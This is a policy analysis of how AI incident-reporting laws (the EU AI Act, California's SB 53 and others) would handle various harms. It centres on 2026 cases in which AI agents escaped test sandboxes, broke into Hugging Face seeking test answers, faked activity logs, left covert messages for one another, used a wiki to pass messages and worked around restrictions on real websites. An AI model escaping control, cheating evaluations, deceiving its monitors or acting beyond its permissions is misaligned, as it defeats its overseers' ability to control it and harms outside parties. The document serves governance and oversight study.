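An impact trigger does nothing for the first victims. When X users were making sexualised images with Grok, they produced about 6,700 an hour at the peak, according to figures that Gomez and colleagues cite. Under Article 73, a provider has up to 15 days to report, and the national authority then has seven days to act. At the peak rate, users could have made

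6,700 × 24 × 22 ≈ 3.5 million

images in that time. The real number would have been lower, since the peak did not last, and Article 73 would not have applied to Grok anyway. But the calculation shows how much harm a fast-spreading misuse can do within the legal deadlines.

Triggers based on harm done mostly exclude near misses. In August 2025 a Zoox robotaxi crossed into the opposing lane and stopped near oncoming traffic (AI Incident Database, Incident 1539). Nobody was hurt, so it would not be a serious incident under the AI Act's definition. In another case, security researchers got into the database of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. Gomez and colleagues rated the actual harm as minor to moderate and the potential harm as severe or catastrophic.

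This exclusion is costly because near misses are usually more common than accidents. Suppose that one in 20 dangerous lane changes ends in a crash, independently of the others. After ten of them, the chance that there has been no crash is

0.95^10 ≈ 60%

so a regulator who hears only about crashes would probably still know nothing, while one who received near-miss reports would have ten cases to study. The EU's medical device rules do cover events that might have led to a death. The only item in the two American laws that works without actual harm is the one on deception, which the break-ins by AI agents in summer 2026 put to the test.

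The European Commission warns that without a filter for seriousness, authorities would receive a flow of reports that require no action. If near misses counted, a robotaxi company might have to report every hard braking. This is a reason to define near misses narrowly rather than leave them out, and aviation authorities have long managed to investigate serious ones.

### Proving that AI was the cause

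The AI Incident Database records claims that an AI-enabled navigation system called TruDi contributed to a patient's stroke during sinus surgery in 2023 (Incident 1528). A surgeon was operating, and strokes also occur in operations without AI. The database can record the claims as allegations, but a company deciding whether to report needs a test for causation. In the Commission's draft, the AI incident is a cause if the harm would probably not have occurred without it.

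That test works poorly when AI raises a risk that already exists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 600 users of a chatbot die by suicide in a year and that 500 of them would have died without it. The chatbot then caused 100 deaths, a terrible toll. But for any one of the 600, the probability that the chatbot made the difference is only

100 ÷ 600 ≈ 17%

so if the company knew nothing more about each case, it would not have to report any of them. In general, a system has to more than double a risk before it becomes the probable cause of a typical case.

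Companies often do know more. For example, a transcript in which a chatbot encourages a user to die makes a causal link much more likely than average. But the company that holds the transcript also decides whether the link is strong enough to report. The draft also excludes harm that results from wrong and unexpected use, which gives the company another argument for not reporting.

SB 53 requires only that a model "materially contributed" to the harm, which is an easier standard to meet. This matters little in practice, because the law also requires more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses.

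### Harm spread over many people

Suppose that criminals use the same kind of AI-made advert to cheat 20,000 people out of $1,000 each. The total loss is

20,000 × $1,000 = $20 million

or 2% of California's threshold. The scam would need a million victims to reach $1 billion, and even then it would count only if all the losses came from a single incident. Fifty separate scams of this size would also cost $1 billion, and no developer would have to report any of them.

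The real cases follow the same pattern. Atherton's roundup lists a man in Indore who lost about $2,000 to an imitation of a relative's voice, an extortion scam over $13,000 in Washington state, and a woman in Ontario who lost $14,000 to a fake cryptocurrency offer. The same scam template often works across borders with a familiar local face, according to the AI Incident Database's previous roundup (2026). Even the largest cases are far below the threshold. A platform that scam networks reportedly used was linked to $75 million in proceeds. The $25.6 million fraud that *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) gives as an example of high-profile harm is about a fortieth of the threshold.

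The AI Act has no dollar threshold, but it also does not clearly add small losses together. Under the draft, assessments of seriousness should generally consider scale and monetary value, but the test for property is whether damage makes an object unusable, with a cost above 5% of the purchase price. That test is a poor fit for stolen savings. The Act has a concept for harm across several countries, the "widespread infringement", but in the draft it only shortens the deadline for an event that already qualifies as a serious incident.

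The same problem affects harm that is not financial. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed signs of a serious mental health problem. Gomez and colleagues call this a "standing condition" because it has no start, no end and no single event to report. They tested their own eight-step procedure on ten incidents, including this one and the Grok images. Both qualified for international attention only after the team grouped the individual cases, and even then harm to dignity or mental health fitted the severity scale badly. The test depends on the team's own judgement, but it shows that the way a rule counts incidents can decide whether they qualify.

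EU law already requires financial firms to add up small computer failures with the same root cause before they check whether the total is large enough to report. This works for a bank because it can see all its own failures. It would work less well for scams, because the 20,000 victims might have seen adverts made with a dozen different tools, and no developer would know about more than a fraction of the losses.

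### The list inside the definition

All three laws contain a list, although impact triggers are supposed to make one unnecessary. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so a provider first has to check Annex I and Annex III. Setzer's death would count as "the death of a person", but a companion chatbot normally matches no entry in either annex, so its provider would have no duty to report under Article 73. The trigger therefore has most of the same gaps as the list of uses.

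Other exceptions shorten the list further:

- For AI in medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law handles the rest.
- Under the Commission's draft, the same limit applies to the critical infrastructure entry in Annex III. An AI failure that blacked out a region would go to the authorities under other EU laws.
- Cars and aircraft have their own safety laws and fall outside Article 73 altogether. The Digital Omnibus probably put machinery in the same position when it moved machinery to that part of Annex I.

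Other laws will cover some of these events, so leaving them out of Article 73 avoids duplicate reports. It also means that no single authority will see all the serious incidents involving AI.

Article 55 separately requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". This covers chatbots and agents that Annex III leaves out, but only if they run on one of these models. The Act defines "serious incident" only for AI systems, so the Code of Practice explains how developers should apply the term to models. The Code keeps the deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days and adds one of 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights. The omnibus also extended Article 73's schedule and fines to Article 75, which covers the supervision of systems built on general-purpose models.

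The definitions are also lists of harms. California's is the narrowest, because a catastrophic risk must involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A $2 billion fraud in which people used a frontier model to write the scripts would not qualify, because people were in charge. Its drafters had to foresee the kind of disaster, much as the drafters of Annex III had to foresee the kind of use.

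Lists of harms probably still age more slowly than lists of uses, since there are a limited number of ways to harm people, such as killing, robbing or discriminating against them. The EU's list also leaves room for interpretation, particularly on fundamental rights. That flexibility makes it harder for providers to be sure whether an event qualifies, and they have to decide within days.

### How many recorded incidents would qualify?

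Nobody has published a count, but the MIT tracker's severity ratings give a ceiling. Giudici and colleagues scored each type of harm in the tracker's 1,498 incidents. Their score rises in step with the average rating, so the average follows from it:

average rating = (12 × score − 1) ÷ 2

A harm rated 1 ("negligible") in every incident would score 0.25, and environmental harm scores 0.2499. An incident rated 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic") adds at least three points above the usual minimum of 1. The number of such incidents therefore can't be much higher than

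1,498 × (average rating − 1) ÷ 3

For direct physical harm, the score of 0.273 gives an average of 1.138 and a ceiling of 69 incidents. The table applies the same calculation to the harms closest to the AI Act's definition, except environmental harm, for which the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* reports only one incident with a direct rating above 1.

| Type of direct harm | Average rating | Most incidents that could be severe or catastrophic |
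|---|---|---|
| Civil rights | 1.40 | 198 |
| Physical | 1.14 | 69 |
| Property | 1.06 | 28 |
| Infrastructure | 1.01 | 4 |
| Environmental | 1.00 | 1 |

If no incident appeared in two rows, the total would be 300, or 20% of the record. A trigger based on severe direct harm of these kinds could have caught at most that many, and probably far fewer, because many incidents have ratings of 2 or 3. The maximum depends on how the scale maps onto the law. Including indirect harm, as the AI Act does, or treating a rating of 3 as serious would raise it to roughly 30%. An older set of ratings in the AI Incident Database has six incidents with severe harm, 12 with moderate harm and 19 with minor harm. These numbers are too small to be conclusive, but they are consistent with a minority of incidents being severe.

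Article 73 would catch fewer, because only the 26% of incidents that the MIT AI Risk Repository classifies as high-risk could qualify. If severity were unrelated to risk class, about 20% of those would be severe enough, or about 5% of all incidents. The true share could be higher, since high-risk systems typically cause harms such as civil rights violations, or lower, since 20% is an upper limit. Mylius's spot checks also showed that the severity ratings are uncertain.

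For SB 53, the share is probably below 1% and may be zero. Only 10 incidents (0.7%) have the top rating for direct financial harm, and most of the other incidents in the record have nothing to do with a frontier model. The database's Incident 3, the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, killed 346 people, but the flight-control software involved was not a frontier model. The tracker rates its physical harm 4, so a rating of 5 can't be used as a proxy for the 50-casualty threshold. A possible exception is the deadly US strike on an Iranian primary school in February 2026, in which an AI targeting system was reportedly implicated. But California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. The RAISE Act would catch the same incidents as SB 53, and its original threshold of 100 casualties would not have caught any additional deaths.

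Official figures will take time to replace these estimates. Under the AI Act, providers report to the authorities, not to the public. California exempts individual reports from its public records law, according to the text at CounselStack, but from January 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year.

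## What did the 2026 break-ins by AI agents show about each kind of trigger?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and nobody was hurt.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the agents were its own. The break-in involved at least two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that the company described as an internal research prototype, never intended for release. Much of the legal argument since then has been about whether laws written mainly for products apply to a test of an unreleased model.

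### No listed use

No entry in the EU AI Act's list of uses describes what happened. The closest covers safety components that protect critical digital infrastructure, whereas these models attacked infrastructure belonging to others. OpenAI would have had no duty under the high-risk rules even if they had already applied.

It is hard to think of an entry on a use-case list that would have helped. Such a list depends on the provider's intended purpose. OpenAI intended to measure how well its models could hack inside a closed environment, and the harm occurred because the models went beyond that purpose. An entry for hacking tests would burden a useful safety practice and miss an agent that breaks into a company while doing some other job.

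### A developer that was already covered

Capability triggers did better because they had put duties on OpenAI before the event. Under California's SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training a model with enough computation, even if it never releases the model. OpenAI has not published the computation behind either model, but the objection state officials raised was about the event, not the company.

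The text in AGORA also requires a large developer's safety framework to deal with catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". The developer must send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets. Legislators had therefore foreseen much of what happened when a powerful unreleased model got around the controls of the company that built it.

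The duties did not prevent the break-in, and outsiders can't tell whether they made OpenAI any more careful, because the summaries are confidential. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at a hearing on 10 August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models let the authorities request information from model providers. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their additional duties. A legal commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), reports more than 30 recipients, including OpenAI, Anthropic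 and Google.

The requests cover security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. The security questions concern whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Since August, the Commission has been able to fine providers that supply incomplete information.

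The AI Office could send these requests without waiting for an incident report. This is an advantage of a capability trigger, provided that the law applies to this conduct, which some lawyers dispute.

### California's reporting duty

At the hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53, said the event "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Pho (2026) recounts the hearing in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, written for the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

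SB 53's exception for evaluations is narrower than some press accounts suggest. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local describes the duty as limited to incidents outside an evaluation. But the law's items on model weights, catastrophic risk and loss of control contain no exception for evaluations. Those items don't cover the break-in, because they require a kind of actual harm that did not occur.

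Only the item on deception contains an exception, and it covers only "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer to get around its controls or monitoring. OpenAI's evaluation was meant to elicit hacking instead. KQED describes a test that comes closer to the exception, because a researcher explicitly asked an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to escape its closed environment and report back. The model did so, and then also found a way to the wider internet.

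If SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, the reason must therefore be one of the other conditions in the item on deception, which Arnold and Llerena (2026) work through in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. When they wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, so the agents might just have used every available means to solve the task.

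That changed in late August, when the evaluators METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that found agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. These findings make deception much easier to argue, but the state had given its view more than two weeks earlier, and on 9 September Mission Local reported no change.

The harder condition to meet is that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk names both cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evasion of the developer's control, and the agents did both. But the risk must also be of a disaster that would reach the law's casualty or damage threshold, and the models had broken into a company to cheat on a test. Arnold and Llerena note that almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises its potential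 for harm, so greater ability alone can't satisfy the condition. Reasonable lawyers could disagree about whether the break-in did.

They also object that the law gets the order backwards, because a developer or regulator often can't tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether the risk has risen, without the kind of facts a report is supposed to provide.

Even a mandatory report would have had to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the model was in internal use. OpenAI's own announcement contained more than that. But a legal duty would have required the company to report the event, which is now largely its own choice. According to Arnold and Llerena, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same way, so a developer could reach the same conclusion in all three states.

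California could still use other laws. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation, and the state sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). A legal nonprofit had already sued under the state's computer crime law, and OpenAI calls that case completely without merit. Courts can apply such laws without a list of AI risks, but only after someone has found out about the event.

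### The European reporting duty

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026), a Lawfare article, argues that the Act required a report in this case but may not require one in future cases. Other lawyers doubt that the Act applied even in this case.

The case against applying the Act begins with its definitions. Huxiu's commentary points out that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release, and that providers' duties depend on placing a model on the EU market. OpenAI's prototype was never meant for the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act very clearly does not apply to development and testing, and called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as put into service because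 it escaped from a test.

A Commission official gave Euronews a different reading. The Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face, which operates worldwide, and Euronews reported that the incident affected customers in the EU.

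The comparison makes sense as policy, since people outside a laboratory need protection whether or not anyone planned to sell the virus. It is weaker as a reading of the text, because an accidental escape is hard to describe as placing something on a market. The Commission could also rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, if that model was already on the EU market in July. No court has ruled on these questions.

California's SB 53 clearly applies to unreleased models, but state officials considered the event too minor to report. The EU's AI Office received a report, but lawyers dispute whether EU law applied to the unreleased model.

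Even if the Act applies, the break-in does not clearly match any of the results that make an incident "serious". Nobody died, and Hugging Face was probably not critical infrastructure. The remaining possibilities are serious harm to property and a breach of fundamental rights, and the Commission interprets both narrowly in its draft guidance. DLA Piper (2025) notes that many terms in the definition are undefined or vague. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, fits better because it explicitly covers cybersecurity breaches, but signing it is voluntary.

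A doubtful case may still be worth reporting because, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. OpenAI had already made the break-in public, so it had little to lose by telling the AI Office. How it handled two less publicised incidents is better evidence of how companies interpret the duty to report.

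### Incidents that outsiders found

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for about two months, making roughly 18,000 posts and using the site to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites a Commission spokesperson who confirmed that a report had arrived but would not say when. The date matters because the Act requires reports "without undue delay" and OpenAI's leadership had known about the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it.

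Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, states that OpenAI did not report the wiki incident. The Next Web's conflicting account is probably more reliable, since a named spokesperson confirmed it, while Euractiv mentions the wiki in passing. Both could be partly right if OpenAI filed its report only after the incident became public.

Euractiv reports mainly on another incident. Independent security researchers said in September that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the alleged attempts. The Commission confirmed that the company had filed no formal incident report.

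If OpenAI's version is right, there may have been nothing serious to report. Even if the researchers are right, an attempt without proven damage could fall short of the Act's definition. Euractiv takes the missing report as a sign that OpenAI interprets its reporting duty fairly narrowly, which is plausible.

After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, and Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark model had reached external systems during an evaluation. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and that in most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended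 live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

In one of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website in July. The site marked it as spam. The police called the two-month delay before Anthropic detected and reported it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). No AI law's harm threshold would cover a tip marked as spam, but the police clearly had an interest in knowing about it.

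The table shows how each incident became public. It includes a smaller escape that OpenAI disclosed the day before it acknowledged the Hugging Face break-in.

| Incident | Who made it public | Report to the EU's AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Yes |
| OpenAI model that left its test environment and posted to GitHub | OpenAI | Not known |
| German-language wiki | Outside researchers | Yes, according to The Next Web; no, according to Euractiv |
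| RubyGems | Outside researchers | No |
| Anthropic model in three organisations | Anthropic | Not known |
| Claude on government and other websites | Anthropic | Not known |
| Meta's Muse Spark in external systems | Meta | Not known |

None of these incidents became public through a mandatory report, partly because such reports go only to the authorities. But three of OpenAI's four incidents came to light through the victim or researchers, which suggests that a developer is not always the first to notice an escape or to speak about it. The Next Web points out that a reporting duty is weak when the provider does not notice the event. Members of the EU's Scientific Panel, independent experts who advise the AI Office, also worry that many incidents go unreported.

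Voluntary disclosure lets the company choose what outsiders may examine. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, but it let METR and Redwood Research examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. Mission Local reports that the two groups also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their findings are still the best public evidence of how the agents behaved, but they don't cover the questions a regulator would want to ask about the company.

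### Would the vetoed bill have covered the break-in?

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's first attempt at a law on frontier models. The bill would have required annual audits by outside firms and the ability to shut a model down. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has neither requirement, and an analysis for the California Legislature calls it "much narrower" than SB 1047.

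Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the break-in, because the bill had several ways to trigger its duties. The text partly supports him, since it defined a reportable incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm", for instance because a model had autonomously behaved in a way that no user requested. The developer would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general, even if nobody had been injured.

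The bill would therefore have dropped SB 53's requirement of either deception or actual harm. But it would still have required the event to raise the risk of a disaster, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest condition to meet in SB 53. OpenAI could have argued that a break-in to get test answers didn't show such an increase. Wiener's claim is plausible, but a regulator or court might have disagreed.

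It is uncertain whether the bill would have prevented the break-in. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, thinks mandatory audits could have helped to stop losses of control of this kind. A yearly audit might have found weak monitoring, but could easily have missed the flaw that let the models out. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have sped up state policy on AI by about two years. Although OpenAI opposed SB 1047, it has asked California to strengthen SB 53 since the break-in (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

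Newsom's office replied that the criticism overlooked SB 53, which it says was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". In his veto message for SB 1047, Newsom had objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. That objection is about smaller models, so a break-in by two of the most capable models doesn't refute it. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had opposed the bill, told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing it. Khanna would prefer federal regulation.

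A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the law's narrow scope, saying SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company ...". That is a fair reason to exclude routine breaches, such as a stolen laptop or a phishing attack on an AI company's payroll, because the office would receive too many irrelevant reports. It is a weaker reason to exclude this event, in which a company's own models attacked another company without any human telling them to. Legislators could have written a category for such attacks without including ordinary breaches.

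### Named in advance but not reportable

SB 53 anticipated the break-in in two of the three ways a law can anticipate an incident. It had named the danger in its findings and placed duties on the developer beforehand. But by the state's reading, the break-in itself created no duty to report, because the law required reports only for much larger harm. The legislators had the right risk in mind but set the reporting threshold too high to include an early, mostly harmless example.

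The later incidents strengthen this criticism. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover the wiki incident or the break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models either. These incidents suggest that the law's reporting threshold excludes most escapes by AI agents, at least until one does serious damage.

The break-ins are much weaker evidence that capability triggers are better than lists of uses. All of them involve frontier developers and most occurred during tests, which is where a capability trigger should do well and a list of uses should do badly. Suppose that each design covered 30% of recorded incidents, roughly what the available figures suggest, with no overlap. Then 30% of incidents would be covered only by the capability trigger, 30% only by the list, and 40% by neither. A single case in which the capability trigger did better would therefore happen fairly often even if the two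 designs were equally good.

This case became famous because it was new and alarming and because the victim went public, so it isn't a random test of the triggers. Judging them by the Dutch benefits scandal would reverse the ranking, since the EU's list covers that kind of system and no compute threshold in force would have come close to covering it.

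## What does this mean for laws on frontier AI systems?

Less than five months after the break-in at Hugging Face, California legislators introduced a bill to make such events reportable. Federal agencies had already published their own definition of such events. Most proposals now under discussion would change what developers have to report, and few would add to a list of uses.

### Widening the duty to report

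*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara for the think tank GovAI, recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Kara also recommends requiring independent investigations of serious cases, specifying which data developers must keep, and making it easier to trace an agent to its developer. Developers would have to fix what failed and share the lessons. Pilot "safe harbours" would spare companies some of the legal consequences if they report early and candidly.

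The best argument for the whole package is what happened after OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the EU's AI Office. EU rules do not require an outside investigation or the sharing of lessons with other developers. METR and Redwood Research did investigate, but on terms OpenAI had agreed to, and they saw only 18 days of activity. Requiring reports of more incidents, without the other changes, would bring in more reports of the same quality.

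According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), an investigator needs logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system, and details of the tools it used. Public databases rarely contain this material, partly because companies don't volunteer anything as sensitive as an agent's written reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, an agent with remote access to a user's computer changed the system until the machine was unusable. A news story can report what happened, but the logs might show whether the agent misread its instructions or never saw an error message.

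OpenAI made a narrower proposal on 21 August, when it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. The company's wording, quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, covers conduct "that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information.

The federal definition is much broader. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which the standards agency NIST wrote with two security agencies, defines a "control incident" as significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise the limits its operator has set. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The definition does not require harm to anyone outside the company. It would probably include an episode that Hoefer (2026) describes in *The Incident Report Is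 Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Anthropic had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications over May and August.

The two definitions give quite different results for known incidents:

| Incident | OpenAI's wording | Federal "control incident" |
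|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI agents on the German-language wiki | Probably not, unless they reached confidential data | Yes |
| Claude's visa applications | No | Yes |
| Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police | No | Probably |
| Replit's agent deleting a customer's database | No | Probably |
| Grok's sexualised images | No | No, because users asked for them |

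OpenAI's wording would have covered its best-known incident but probably not the wiki, which the company had not yet publicly acknowledged. The Grok images probably hurt more people than the other five incidents combined, but neither definition includes them.

Regulators usually object that there would be too many reports. Suppose one developer runs 100,000 agent tasks a day and one in 10,000 breaks a limit. That would be ten control incidents a day, or 3,650 a year. Requiring reports only for "significant" incidents would exclude many of these, and aviation suggests that an agency can handle the rest. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, mostly from pilots. Its analysts look for hazards that need a quick warning and don't investigate every report. An emergency office would struggle if it treated every report as an emergency, so it would need to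 triage them. Singer and colleagues list triage among the choices California still has to make about SB 53.

A more worrying objection is that companies may look less hard for incidents if they must report what they find. Say that finding an incident is worth *B* to a developer, because it can fix the flaw, and that reporting it costs *R* in lawsuits and bad publicity. Looking costs *c*. If the developer doesn't look, an outsider finds the incident with probability *q*, which costs the developer *L*. It is then in the developer's interest to look only if

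B + q × L > R + c

With invented values of $1 million for *B* and *c*, $5 million for *R* and $20 million for *L*, the developer looks only if *q* is above 25%. A safe harbour that cut *R* to $2 million would lower this threshold to 10%. Rules on data retention and on tracing agents also help, because they raise *q* by making outsiders more likely to discover incidents. *q* may already be fairly high for recent incidents, since outsiders were the first to reveal three of OpenAI's four.

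Hoefer points out that a candid report, which states what engineers knew and when, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. If a safe harbour protects the report too well, the people an agent harmed may lose their best evidence. Aviation has a workable compromise, in which the regulator waives penalties for pilots who promptly report an unintended violation, unless there was an accident or a crime.

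Pilots also send their reports to NASA, which can't punish them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, treats whether reports should go to a regulator or a non-regulatory agency as one of the main design questions. The federal guidance directs reports partly to a centre within NIST. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at that centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which has raised doubts about the centre's independence. Companies may be less candid if they think their reports will reach politicians.

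### Combining triggers

SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already use a compute threshold to determine whom they cover and a harm threshold to determine when most reports are required. Several current bills would also require reports of near harm. A more complete law would also list the uses it regulates in institutions that make decisions about people. The EU's AI Act comes closest, since Annex III lists such uses and the most capable models have separate duties, but its definition of a serious incident still requires actual harm.

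The appeal of this approach is that it uses each trigger where it works well. A list suits a benefits office with a simple scoring program, a compute trigger suits a developer that can't know every use of its model, and a trigger based on harm or near harm suits accidents that nobody predicted. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on safety frameworks for frontier models in the laws and bills of several states, so the part of the approach based on capability has fairly broad support.

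The combination would still miss a lot. Even if the EU's list and a threshold of 10^25 operations never covered the same incident, together they would cover only about 60% of the record. Far fewer would lead to a report if the law required severe harm, since at most about 20% of recorded incidents were severe. If severity were unrelated to coverage, the share would be no more than

0.60 × 0.20 = 12%

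Near misses would raise the number of reports, but the databases can't show by how much.

Of the ten cases compared earlier, the combination would probably cover six: the four on the EU's list, plus Grok and Replit's coding agent. It would miss deepfake fraud, the faked Slovak recording, the Belgian chatbot and the invented citations in *Mata v. Avianca*. Models far below any threshold were almost certainly enough for the first three. A lawyer who submitted invented citations today would probably be using a model above the threshold, but a $5,000 fine would not count as serious harm under any reporting law.

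California has addressed part of this remainder in other laws. According to the Governor of California's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state already has laws on companion chatbots, deepfakes and fraud. Each law covers a specific use, so California also relies on lists but keeps them in separate statutes.

### Letting incidents change the rules

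An incident that a law misses matters less if it quickly leads to a better law. The AI Act is reviewed yearly, and Article 7 gives a limited power to add high-risk uses. SB 53 is also reviewed yearly, but the review produces only advice to the legislature. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would require developers to report incidents after deployment and have a government agency help amend their safety procedures. This could be much faster than legislation, but officials would share responsibility for procedures they may understand less well than the developer does.

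Drug control is a useful test because legislators have spent decades trying to keep its lists up to date. Around 1970, the United States and Britain passed laws that named the substances they controlled. Chemists could then alter a molecule slightly and sell a drug that was not on the list. The EU's drugs agency recorded 24 new psychoactive substances in 2009 and 101 in 2014.

Legislators first let officials ban new drugs faster. US authorities have been able to ban a substance temporarily since 1984, and British ministers got a similar power in 2011. In March 2011 the US Drug Enforcement Administration used its power against five synthetic cannabinoids, and manufacturers soon switched to others. Bans came sooner, but the authorities still had to wait for each new drug to appear.

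The United States also tried a general clause. Its Analogue Act of 1986 covers substances intended for human consumption that are "substantially similar" to certain listed drugs. In 1992 a federal judge in Colorado found the clause too vague to apply to one drug, after chemists disagreed about whether the drug was similar enough. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015) the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew the substance was illegal, or knew the features that made it an analogue. Both rulings protected people from punishment under a rule they could not have understood, but also made the clause harder to use.

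Britain went furthest. Its Psychoactive Substances Act of 2016 bans the supply of anything that produces a psychoactive effect, with exceptions for products such as alcohol, caffeine and medicines. The results were mixed:

- More than 300 shops closed or stopped selling the drugs, according to the Home Office's 2018 review.
- The share of people aged 16 to 24 in England and Wales who had used them in the past year fell from 2.6% to 1.2%.
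- Deaths involving such drugs in England and Wales fell from 123 in 2016 to 61 in 2017, but rose again to 125 in 2018.
- Street dealers took over much of the supply, and use remained common among homeless people.

The act wasn't the only cause of the decline, since China, where many of the drugs came from, had banned more than 100 of them in late 2015. The act also caused confusion. In 2017 two trials collapsed over whether nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, counted as an exempt medicine. The Court of Appeal then ruled that it did not when people sold it for recreation. In 2023 Parliament added nitrous oxide to the ordinary list of controlled drugs, so legislators evidently still saw some value in naming a drug even when they had a general clause.

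A middle course is to list whole categories. In 2018 the US authorities temporarily banned the whole family of fentanyl-related substances instead of adding them one by one. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that police encounters with the previously unlisted members of the family had fallen by about 90%. But the ban also covered substances with no opioid effect, which made research on them harder. Nitazenes, which are opioids outside the fentanyl family, have since spread.

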